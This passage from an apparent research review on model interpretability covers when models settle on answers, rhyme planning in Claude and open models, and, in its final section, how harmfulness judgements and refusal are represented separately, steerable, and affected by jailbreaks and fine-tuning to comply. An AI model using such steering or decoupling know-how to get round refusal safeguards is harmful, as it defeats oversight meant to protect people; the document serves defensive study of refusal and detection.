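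The follow-up therefore gives no clear evidence that the model prepares the last letter in advance. The result for word length is less clear. Word length was 9 points more readable at the word when the question came first, in all 16 models, and the change of opening words accounted for only 6 points. The main test did not include word length, and the wording could still explain an effect of this size. But preparation would be most useful for a property that the word's tokens do not already contain, so this result deserves a separate experiment.

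### An intermediate fact that forms early

The main counter-evidence comes from questions that chain two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", a model needs to identify John Lennon, called the bridge entity, whom the prompt never names. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) studied such questions in six Llama and Pythia models. It excluded questions that a model could answer without the first entity (the song, in this example) or without the first relation ("performer").

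The study used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a second prompt written to make the model describe what the state encodes. At the last token of "Imagine", the method produced the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. When Llama-3-8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at that token around layer 9 of 32 on average. The final answer first appeared at the last token of the prompt around layer 14.

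Being able to decode Lennon at "Imagine" does not prove that the model uses that information. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* tested for causation in Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". At the city's name, it replaced only the part of the state that represents the country, using the state from a prompt with a different country. This switched the answer to the other country's capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did. At the last token, a probe could read the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing even the whole state at the layer tested did not change the answer. The model thus computes the country and uses it before the last token.

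Even so, these models may not keep a running answer. By "Imagine", the prompt has named both relations, so the text already determines "Yoko Ono", but Biran and colleagues traced that answer mainly to the next token, "is". In their account, the model forms only an intermediate fact early on. They argue that this order causes errors because the model must retrieve the second fact in the layers that remain. Moving a state from a later layer back to an earlier one fixed 32% to 66% of wrong answers, although they counted an answer as fixed if any pair of layers worked.

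Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models always retrieve the facts in order. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps and often decoded the final answer at the subject's name too. In four-step questions, Llama-3-8B's final answer first appeared at the last token around layer 4 on average, slightly earlier than the first bridge entity appeared at the subject. They did not see this inversion in two-step questions.

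An answer that appears before its supporting facts could be a guess from the wording. Liu and colleagues call it an "intuition-like" signal, and they warn that Patchscopes can be noisy in early layers. Their results weaken the case for a strict sequence but do not show that the model had settled on the answer by layer 4.

### Small models that do keep a state

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models to track the order of a few objects through a series of rearrangements. The models had to output the current order after every rearrangement, so each position had to contain that order by the last layer. Even so, the models did not pass the order from one token to the next, which would have taken one layer per rearrangement, or 100 layers for these sequences.

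Instead, the models combined neighbouring rearrangements in blocks that doubled in length at each layer. If $a_t$ is the rearrangement at position *t*, the state there after layer ℓ represents

$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^{\ell}+1} \cdots a_t$$

After one layer, a position has combined its own rearrangement with the one before it. Each further layer doubles the number of rearrangements covered, so seven layers are enough for 100. Some models also used a shortcut that first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Models with and without the shortcut failed abruptly on sequences much longer than those in training.

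Li and colleagues show that a transformer can keep a running state at every position, but their training required one. Ordinary next-token training can also produce a running state if the next token depends on it. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes small transformers trained on sequences from random processes with hidden states. A linear readout at every position recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states, which are what the model needs to predict the next symbol. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains how attention can build these probabilities at each position by adding up contributions from earlier tokens, with more distant tokens contributing less.

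### Why the cases differ

In the boxes prompts, a model can predict most of the text before the question without a full inventory. Knowing where the apple is would help it predict the "0" in "Move the apple in Box 0", but ordinary training text probably contains few such passages. Lack of training may therefore explain the missing inventory better than any limit of the architecture. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that pretrained models track states less well than models trained directly on the task, and less well than theory allows.

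The model can retrieve bridge entities from its weights, unlike box contents. Geva and colleagues found that many associations with a subject already appear at its name in the early layers, and the performer of "Imagine" is the sort of association that would be among them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in a model trained on two-step facts, a bridge entity was readable at a similar point, by layer 5 at the word for the first relation.

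Combining facts that only the prompt contains seems to be much harder. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question about one person's birth year. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat random guessing when they had to answer directly.

For lists, the position of the question also matters. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to find, for example, the fruit in a list. When the question came after the list, a few attention heads at the end of the prompt encoded what to look for. Transplanting this signal from a "find the fruit" prompt into a "find the vehicle" prompt made the model choose the fruit. Such transplants worked in 86% of cases.

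When the question came before the list, the same transplant worked poorly. Sharma and colleagues found that the model relied more on marking each item as a match or not as it read the list. The same model can therefore evaluate items while reading them or afterward, depending on whether the question comes first. Acharya and colleagues may have found no clear preparation for the last letter because their prompts had only one word, so the model had nothing to select from.

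## When does a model settle on a word well before writing it?

In the experiments on facts, sums and boxes, the answer came right after the prompt. But when a model is given the first line of a couplet, it writes most of the second line before it reaches the rhyming word. Choosing that word early can help it write a line that leads naturally to the rhyme.

If a poem's first line ends in "fright", that cue word fixes the sound of the rhyme but not the rhyming word, which could be "night", "light" or "sight". The line break that follows is its own token, the newline, and is often the final prompt token. A model that planned would have picked the rhyming word, or at least narrowed it down, by the newline, while one that improvised would pick it only at the token just before that word.

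### Candidate rhymes at the newline in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a small number of active features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to "rabbit".

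Some of the most important features were active at the newline, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

The researchers then ran a position sweep, which repeats the same intervention at each token position and compares the effects. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made Claude end its line with that word in 70% of cases.

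The intervention also affected the words in between. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit", without the comparison to an animal. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two effects. In forward planning, an earlier state represents something about a later word and helps cause the model to write it. In backward planning, that state also shapes the words leading up to the later word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give an example of forward planning without backward planning. A state at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" may well represent Austin and cause the model to write it later, but the model would write "is" in any case.

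The sweep covered a single poem, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features, or Claude does not always settle on a word early.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a newer readout and reports a similar result for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. One language model describes an activation in ordinary text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The description included a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit". Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* places this readout at the newline. By itself, the readout shows only that the word can be decoded from the activation. The describing model starts out as a copy of Claude, so it might work out "rabbit" from a state that contains only the carrot and the sound of "grab it". The couplet had also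 been public since 2025, and Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training.

### What probes find in open models

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for signs that models settle on a rhyme before writing it. They tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They had the models complete 1,200 couplets and trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from a single state. Some probes used the state at the cue word, some the state at the newline, and some the state at a token after the newline.

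The rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, probes at the newline of the largest models did far better than that, and also better than probes at the first token of the second line. The gap between the two positions grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was not clearly different from zero.

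The probes do worse on tokens in the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme and can draw on everything before them. The models therefore seem to leave the information at the end of the first line and retrieve it when it is needed, rather than carry it along from token to token.

A probe could predict the rhyme word accurately at the newline even if the model has not yet picked one. A probe trained on a thousand couplets can learn that lines after "fright" often end in "night". It could then predict "night" from a state that records only the cue word, much as the readout did with the letter in the coloured-box example. Ma and Rui raise a related concern that the newline may pick up information about the cue word through attention without any later token using it.

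### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

To find out which states the models use, Ma and Rui used activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue word, such as "fright" and "fear", and continue a few words into the second line. They took the state at the cue word or the newline from one run and inserted it into the other, one layer at a time, and counted how often the finished line rhymed with the other cue word. In one successful case, a line that should have rhymed with "fright" ended in "appear".

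In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the cue word worked well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the newline began to work, and at layer 33 it switched the rhyme in 63% of lines. Ma and Rui call this a handoff because the state at the cue word determines the rhyme at first, and the state at the newline determines it in later layers. The 63% figure is rough because it comes from only five prompt pairs (95% interval: 48% to 78%). A cross-check with a different intervention and many more prompts switched the rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines between layers 30 and 40.

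Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no handoff. Patching the cue word was effective throughout, and patching the newline had almost no effect. Even when Ma and Rui replaced the newline's state in all layers at once, the rhyme switched in only 1% of lines in Qwen3-32B and 2% in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% in Gemma-3-27B. None of the other eleven models exceeded 7%, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 was at 0%. Size alone cannot explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is Gemma's architecture or its training.

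The handoff from the cue word to the newline was traced to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these heads attend almost exclusively from the newline to the cue word. Patching any single head, or the top three together, had no measurable effect, but patching all five switched the rhyme in 46% of lines. Testing only one site at a time would have missed this route.

A stricter test isolates the path from the cue word through these heads to the newline:

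1. Run the original prompt with only the cue word's state replaced, and record what the five heads write at the newline.
2. Run the original prompt again with nothing changed except those five outputs.

This switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did the feedforward blocks at the newline.

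Patching the newline's state is enough to change the rhyme, but Gemma-3-27B can also rhyme without that state. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the cue word, the newline or both, and the model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both. With only one blocked, it still rhymed well, although its second lines led up to the rhyme somewhat less reliably. In the later layers, the model therefore seems to usually get the rhyme from the newline, but it can use the cue word instead.

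### A sound or a particular word?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 versions of models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, steering, adds a vector to the state at one position while the model writes. To move a model from one rhyme sound to another, they averaged its states over 85 first lines for each sound and took the difference:

$$v = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{target}} - \bar{x}_{\text{source}}\big)$$

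Here $\bar{x}$ is the average state at the chosen layer and position, and the factor 1.5 makes the effect more consistent.

Steering at the cue word worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct one did without steering. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Success at the cue word is weak evidence of planning, though Maar and colleagues take their results as evidence that planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters. A vector that makes the state at "wing" resemble the state at "light" changes which sound the model has to match. A model that looked up the cue word only at the end of the second line, and improvised, would also produce a different rhyme. The cue word's state certainly affects the rhyme, but it may supply only part of what the model needs to choose it, like the letter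 in the coloured-box example.

An effect at the newline is more interesting because it shows that the model has moved the information to a new place and uses it there. But Gemma seems to store mostly a sound there rather than a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer both Gemma models at the newline towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. This shifted the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering between sounds did. They found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B does not respond to the newline in this way.

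Among these studies, the clearest evidence that a model picks a particular word at the newline comes from Claude. The first line already determines the sound, so a model that represents only the sound at the newline has not yet chosen among the words that fit.

### Does the second line lead up to the rhyme?

If a model uses its choice of rhyme while writing the second line, the words before the rhyme should make it easier to predict. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to fill in the missing word. In all the models, the word filled in had the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme sound led to that sound about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

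In one example, Gemma-2-9B followed a line about freedom ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two versions diverge at the third word, well before the last.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They traced features through the models during couplet completion and found that larger models begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending activate and cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the rhyme sound. This fits Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 depends on the cue word throughout.

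Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The words before the rhyme also changed, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. When steered towards the new rhyme, the model produced it about equally often whether it was completing the altered line or the original one.

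| Model | Changing the cue word's state | Changing the newline's state | Do the words before the rhyme prepare for it? | Studies of the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No effect with features for planned words | Changes the rhyme | Yes, in the examples tested | |
| Gemma-3-27B | Changes the rhyme, mainly in early layers | Changes the rhyme from about layer 30 | Yes | Ma and Rui; Maar and colleagues |
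| Gemma-2-9B | Changes the rhyme | Changes the rhyme | Yes | Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma-3, 1B to 12B | Changes the rhyme | Little or no effect | To some extent | Ma and Rui; Maar and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 4B to 32B | Changes the rhyme | Little or no effect | Disputed | Ma and Rui; Maar and colleagues; Hanna and Ameisen |
| Llama-3, 1B to 70B | Changes the rhyme | Little or no effect | To some extent, in the smaller models tested | Ma and Rui; Maar and colleagues |

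The studies' findings closely match on where the information is used. They differ mainly on backward planning in Qwen3, which may be because the studies tested for it differently. The measure that Maar and colleagues use includes preparation right before the rhyme. After "in the", for example, "night" is already more likely than most other words, even if the model had not planned a rhyme at the start of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen3-14B that promote a specific word, such as "night", shortly before the model writes "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets. The vector that Maar and colleagues use may also encode subject as well as sound, since lines ending in "night" and "light" tend to share a subject.

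### One word ahead

Early choices are easier to demonstrate when the model writes the chosen word soon afterward. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The correct article depends on the noun, so a model has to predict the noun before it writes "a" or "an". Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where it was correct.

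At the final prompt token, that model had active features for "accountant", although the next token was an article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched these features off, the probability of "an" fell. When the model had chosen wrongly, amplifying the features raised that probability. The effect was much weaker when they held all other features fixed, so the noun's features act largely through intermediate features that promote "an".

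The same pattern appeared when the answer was a number. When a model is asked how many dogs remain after four of five have left, it has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes "1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but sometimes failed to use it when choosing the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma-3-27B, using a question about how many keys are left when four of seven are lost. Steering at the question mark towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. The verb alone could not have caused the wrong number, because the model never answered "1" when Maar and colleagues put "is" into the prompt without steering. This prompt was one of the most responsive, and steering rarely changed the number across the whole test.

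In the article and dog examples, the model settles on the content word one step before writing it, but not until the final token of the prompt.

### A peak at the final prompt token in small models

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to reproduce the position sweep from Claude in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. One prompt was a four-line poem, missing its last word, whose third line ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed transcoder features for words like "about" and added a feature for "around", at one token position at a time. In Gemma, the probability of "around" as the next word stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the final prompt token, where it rose to 0.457. In a similar sweep in Llama, the probability of "that" reached 0.777, also at the final prompt token.

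The first version of the paper, from April 2026, presented this as a replication of the Claude result. A correction in July narrowed the claim. The intervention works at a single position in both cases, but in Claude that position is the newline, several tokens before the rhyme, while in the small models it is the token immediately before the rhyme, and intervening at the newline has no effect. The correction also withdrew an analysis that seemed to detect rhyme features in the models' own activity, because that analysis used activations from the wrong point in the network.

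### How much of the peak comes from measuring the next word?

A peak at the final position is what one would expect from almost any intervention if the experiment measures the very next word. A vector *v* added to the residual stream at one position remains in the sum there, and the next word's score comes from the final position *n*. If $u_w$ is the row of the output matrix for word *w*, then, ignoring the rescaling before the output, adding *v* at position *i* changes the score by roughly

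$$\Delta s_w \approx \begin{cases} u_w \cdot v + \text{indirect effects} & \text{if } i = n \\ \text{indirect effects only} & \text{if } i < n \end{cases}$$

At an earlier position, the added vector can influence the next word only if attention carries some of its effect to the final position. No attention remains to do this in the last layer, so the peak at the final position is unavoidable. Jacopin also selected features whose vectors point towards the vector of a particular word, which makes the direct term large.

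*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested this explanation by replacing the chosen feature with random ones. In Gemma-2-2B, all ten random features raised the probability of their own favoured word most at the final prompt token, as did nine of ten in Llama-3.2-1B and six of ten in a small Qwen3 model. The location of the peak therefore depends mostly on how the effect is measured.

The chosen features raised the probability of their words to as much as 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, while no random feature raised its own word above 0.003. This shows that the chosen features are effective at making the model write a word, but not that the model uses them to choose one. In the unmodified runs, these features were inactive at the final prompt token, so "suppressing" them removed nothing and only pushed the state in the opposite direction.

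The flat part of the curve is more informative than the peak. In Claude, the intervention worked only at the newline, even though the same direct route to the output existed at the end of the line. In the small models, intervening at the newline had no effect. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic found its features by tracing back from the word "rabbit", whereas Jacopin looked for features that directly promote a word as output. That search could have missed features that represent a planned word without promoting it as the next token.

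### Letting the model write the whole line

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin cut the prompts at the newline after the third line, steered the models at that point, and had them generate the entire fourth line. This produced 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and transcoder.

In the main Gemma-2-2B test, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end barely changed. One steered line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymed with "about".

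By the measure Jacopin set in advance, the number of lines ending in the new sound rose slightly, from 21 to 38 out of 720, but many of these lines merely repeated "around". Among lines where the injected word did not appear before the last word, the number fell from 20 to 4. None of the four combinations showed a clear shift towards the new rhyme. The test could have missed an effect of a few per cent, but not one close to the 70% reported for Claude.

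Activation patching does not depend on transcoder features. To test Gemma-2-2B, Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the newline except for the last word of the third line, then replaced the newline's state in every layer with the state from the other poem. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 without, a difference that chance could explain. The test covers one small model that rhymes in fewer than a third of these lines, so the result can't be extended to Claude, but it agrees with what Ma and Rui found in every Gemma-3 model below 27 billion parameters.

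The two poems' states at the newline differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925 (identical directions would give 1). They differed only because the third line ended in a different word, so the newline state contained information about that word. A probe could probably recover it, as Ma and Rui's probes recovered the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B. But in both models, replacing the newline state left the rhyme almost unchanged.

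## Which judgements can be read before the end of the prompt?

A chat model processes only a few tokens of fixed text between the end of a request and the start of its reply, whereas a model completing a couplet writes several words before the rhyme. If someone asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, the model has all the evidence on whether the request is harmful by the last word of the question. The chat template then adds the post-instruction tokens, which close the user's message and open the reply. The model predicts the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens, so it could judge the request at one position and settle on a response at another.

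### Harmfulness at the last word, refusal at the last token

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the state at the last token of the user's instruction with the state at the last template token after it. They chose these positions because chat models refused the same harmful instructions much less often without the template tokens that normally follow. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on computation at those tokens, though the unfamiliar format could also lower refusal by itself.

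At each position, they took the harmful instructions that the model refused and the harmless ones that it accepted, and treated the two sets of states as reference clusters. These clusters differ in both harmfulness and refusal. To separate the two, the researchers tested instructions on which the model had made a mistake. In one version of the test, they compared a state *h* with the two cluster centres:

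$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive value means that the state is closer to the refused harmful instructions.

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepts it | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refuses it | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

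The states therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's response at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other post-instruction tokens and the tokens just before them. The last instruction token was the only position where the states for both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model. The judgement may stay at that position, or it may also be present at later tokens, where a stronger refusal signal hides it from this measure.

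The researchers acknowledge that the clusters are also consistent with another explanation. A model might accept a harmful instruction because, by the end of the template, it has misjudged the instruction as harmless. The last state would then still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly.

### Steering the judgement without the refusal

Zhao and colleagues steered Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 with two directions. They computed a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token, and a refusal direction at the last post-instruction token. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal alone could not distinguish the two directions.

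They therefore changed the task so that the model would answer affirmatively when it judged a request harmful. The prompt described what a user wanted to do, asked whether this could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The slides by Zhao and colleagues give two examples.

| What the user wants to make | Answer without steering | After steering along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
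|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb example is more informative. Adding the refusal direction moves the answer to "No", meaning that making a bomb could not cause harm, whereas a harm signal would have pushed the answer toward "Yes".

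In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a real refusal would mean declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may mainly trigger words that mean refusal. They left open whether models represent declining to answer as a separate concept.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the steering test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. It flipped none in a follow-up on Llama that matched the steering strength and added a random direction for comparison. The study's causal evidence therefore comes from Qwen alone.

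### How much of the signal is the last word itself?

The state at the last instruction token also represents that token, which can distort the measurement. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, computed a harmfulness direction at this position in small models from 75 pretraining runs. The identity of the last instruction token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the harm reading across prompts in 71 of the models, and 3% to 5% in the other four.

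A likely reason is that the harmful and harmless instructions they used to compute the direction tended to end differently. Of the harmful ones, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, most of which presumably ended in punctuation. The direction may therefore have captured mainly how the sentence ended. When Chang and colleagues compared only prompts with the same last token, in most cases readings from different pretraining runs on the same data still correlated at 0.74 on average, so the models share some signal beyond the last token.

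The same flaw could produce the clusters at the last instruction token if harmful and harmless instructions tended to end differently. It explains the steering results less well, because steering along a direction that encodes final punctuation should not make a model call a cake harmful.

A low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is also weaker evidence of two separate concepts when the directions are computed at different positions, because the change of position may account for much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction from a later position. When both directions were computed at the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977, because most refused requests are also harmful.

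### A detector that uses the earlier position

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness clusters to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its state falls in. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. On one group of disguised harmful requests to Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 17.8%. This is the most favourable comparison they highlight, and they describe Latent Guard's overall performance as comparable or better. Every request in that group was harmful, so the 75% does not measure false alarms, but Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

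The harm signal changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. Training can evidently change the response without removing the earlier judgement.

### Which judgements does refusal depend on?

Reblitz-Richardson studied the template token just before the reply in four open models. The states at this token varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions. At content positions, the number was more than 33 in the three models for which the paper gives a figure. Moral content was easy to decode at the tokens of the request itself, but the standard test could not have detected it at the template token, where even known moral directions scored below chance.

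Reblitz-Richardson transplanted parts of the state between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3-7B to find out what the decision uses. Sixteen directions for moral content reproduced 66% of a full transplant's effect on the model's moral judgement, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. This suggests that refusal uses a narrow harm signal and little of the other moral information. However, a related test of the gap between judgement and refusal was too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

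In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral content accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Transplants that removed harmful content consistently reduced the model's refusal signal only below layer 15 of 32, so its refusal seems to become fixed by the middle layers.

### Training the two signals to appear together

If a model can register harm and still comply, strengthening the link between the two signals might help. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the two directions at the same positions as Zhao and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B they were most similar around layer 12 and furthest apart in the late layers, and the pattern held across five model families. The researchers then fine-tuned models with an extra loss on harmful prompts:

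$$L_h = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine between the state at the template token and the refusal direction, and *m* is a target. The loss falls to zero only when both cosines are high enough. On harmless prompts, a matching loss discourages high values of both.

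HARC reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 43% to 9%. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on one test and rose from 7.4% to 8.1% on another, and average capability barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced attack success to 16% but raised refusals on the first of these tests to 23.9%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of linking the signals, because HARC also penalises changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts.

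Chua and colleagues also applied the loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply. They had found that a harm signal missing from the prompt could appear once the model was writing harmful text. In such cases the evidence comes from the reply, so no position in the prompt could show the same signal.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found in *LLM-VA* that the judgement of safety and the decision to answer lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Their method edits the model's weights directly to align the two directions, so that the model's willingness to answer depends on that judgement.

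### One judgement in six languages

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) tested whether the harm signal depends on language. The study computed a harmfulness direction for each of six languages in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. At layer 11 of 19, the directions for Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.95 with each other and 0.90 with the English one. The model still refuses harmful requests less reliably in the Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that this gap in refusals arises after the model detects harm, although harm was also about 7 percentage points easier to decode in English.

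In this model, refusal seems to form after the prompt ends. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass raised the score of refusal words at that layer, but the effect disappeared by the output. Adding it again at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it otherwise answered, and only 4% of benign ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful cases.

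The result may be specific to models that reason in writing before they respond. Kompella and Mahajan did not test this claim on their second model, which does not reason this way. An experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, which does, gives some support. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with text that treated seven benign requests as harmful, the model refused all seven.

### Sentiment, pain and the assistant's reactions

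Sentiment, like harmfulness, can appear early. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that models store a summary of a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation after it, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. On a film-review task, removing the sentiment direction everywhere reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 76%. Removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%, so the model was using the summaries stored there.

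Bianco and Shiller compared the last five token positions in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026). They asked Gemma-2-9B to choose 1, 2 or 3 and score as many points as possible. Some prompts attached a stated level of pain to choosing 3, and others attached pleasure to choosing 2. The figures below are for the residual stream after each of the first 16 of the model's 42 layers.

| Quantity | Best score at the last token | Best score over the last five tokens | Position of the best score |
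|---|---|---|---|
| Pain or pleasure (1 is perfect separation) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Last token |
| Intensity of pain (share of variance explained) | 0.65 | 0.71 | Three tokens before the last |
| Intensity of pleasure (share of variance explained) | 0.64 | 0.81 | One token before the last |
| Correlation of the pain–pleasure direction with the scores for "2" and "3" | 0.71 | 0.99 | One token before the last |

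The prompt gives the intensity well before any of these five positions, so the model could represent it at all of them. But the comparison favours the earlier positions, because the maximum over five positions cannot be lower than the score at one of them. Bianco and Shiller also tested their readouts on the same prompts they used to fit them, with only ten numerical and eight verbal intensities for each feeling.

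If pain and pleasure prompts lead to different digit scores, a direction that only separates the two kinds of prompt will correlate with those scores. The correlation of 0.99 therefore does not show that the model's digit prediction had formed one token before the end. Bianco and Shiller intervened only at the last token, so they did not test whether the model uses the earlier states.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a broader effect. It compares a model before and after its training as an assistant, using the J-lens, which lists words that an internal state tends to make the model say now or later. After this training, words for reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. The next token at those positions is part of the user's message, so these words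 are not predictions of the next token. The lens shows that a reaction can be decoded at those positions, but not that it determines the reply.

In all of these cases, the text contains all the evidence for the judgement before the model has to produce an output. For example, a request can be clearly dangerous by its last word, and a phrase clearly negative by the comma. The ceiling therefore does not apply as it did on the seven-box prompt, where the text had not yet named the box.

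Complete evidence does not guarantee that a judgement can be read early, though. The text "226 − 68" determines its result, but that result became readable only at the equals sign. Judgements about tone or danger may form sooner because they help predict the rest of the message, which would make them what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs.

An assistant's sympathy is harder to explain this way, since it hardly helps to predict the user's next word. Training as an assistant usually scores only the reply, so it may teach the model to prepare a reaction at the user's tokens for use in the reply. Alternatively, the model may process the user's message and the reply with the same circuits, so that a reaction that training strengthens in the reply also appears at the user's tokens, where it serves no purpose.

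## When does the answer settle if other tokens come between question and answer?

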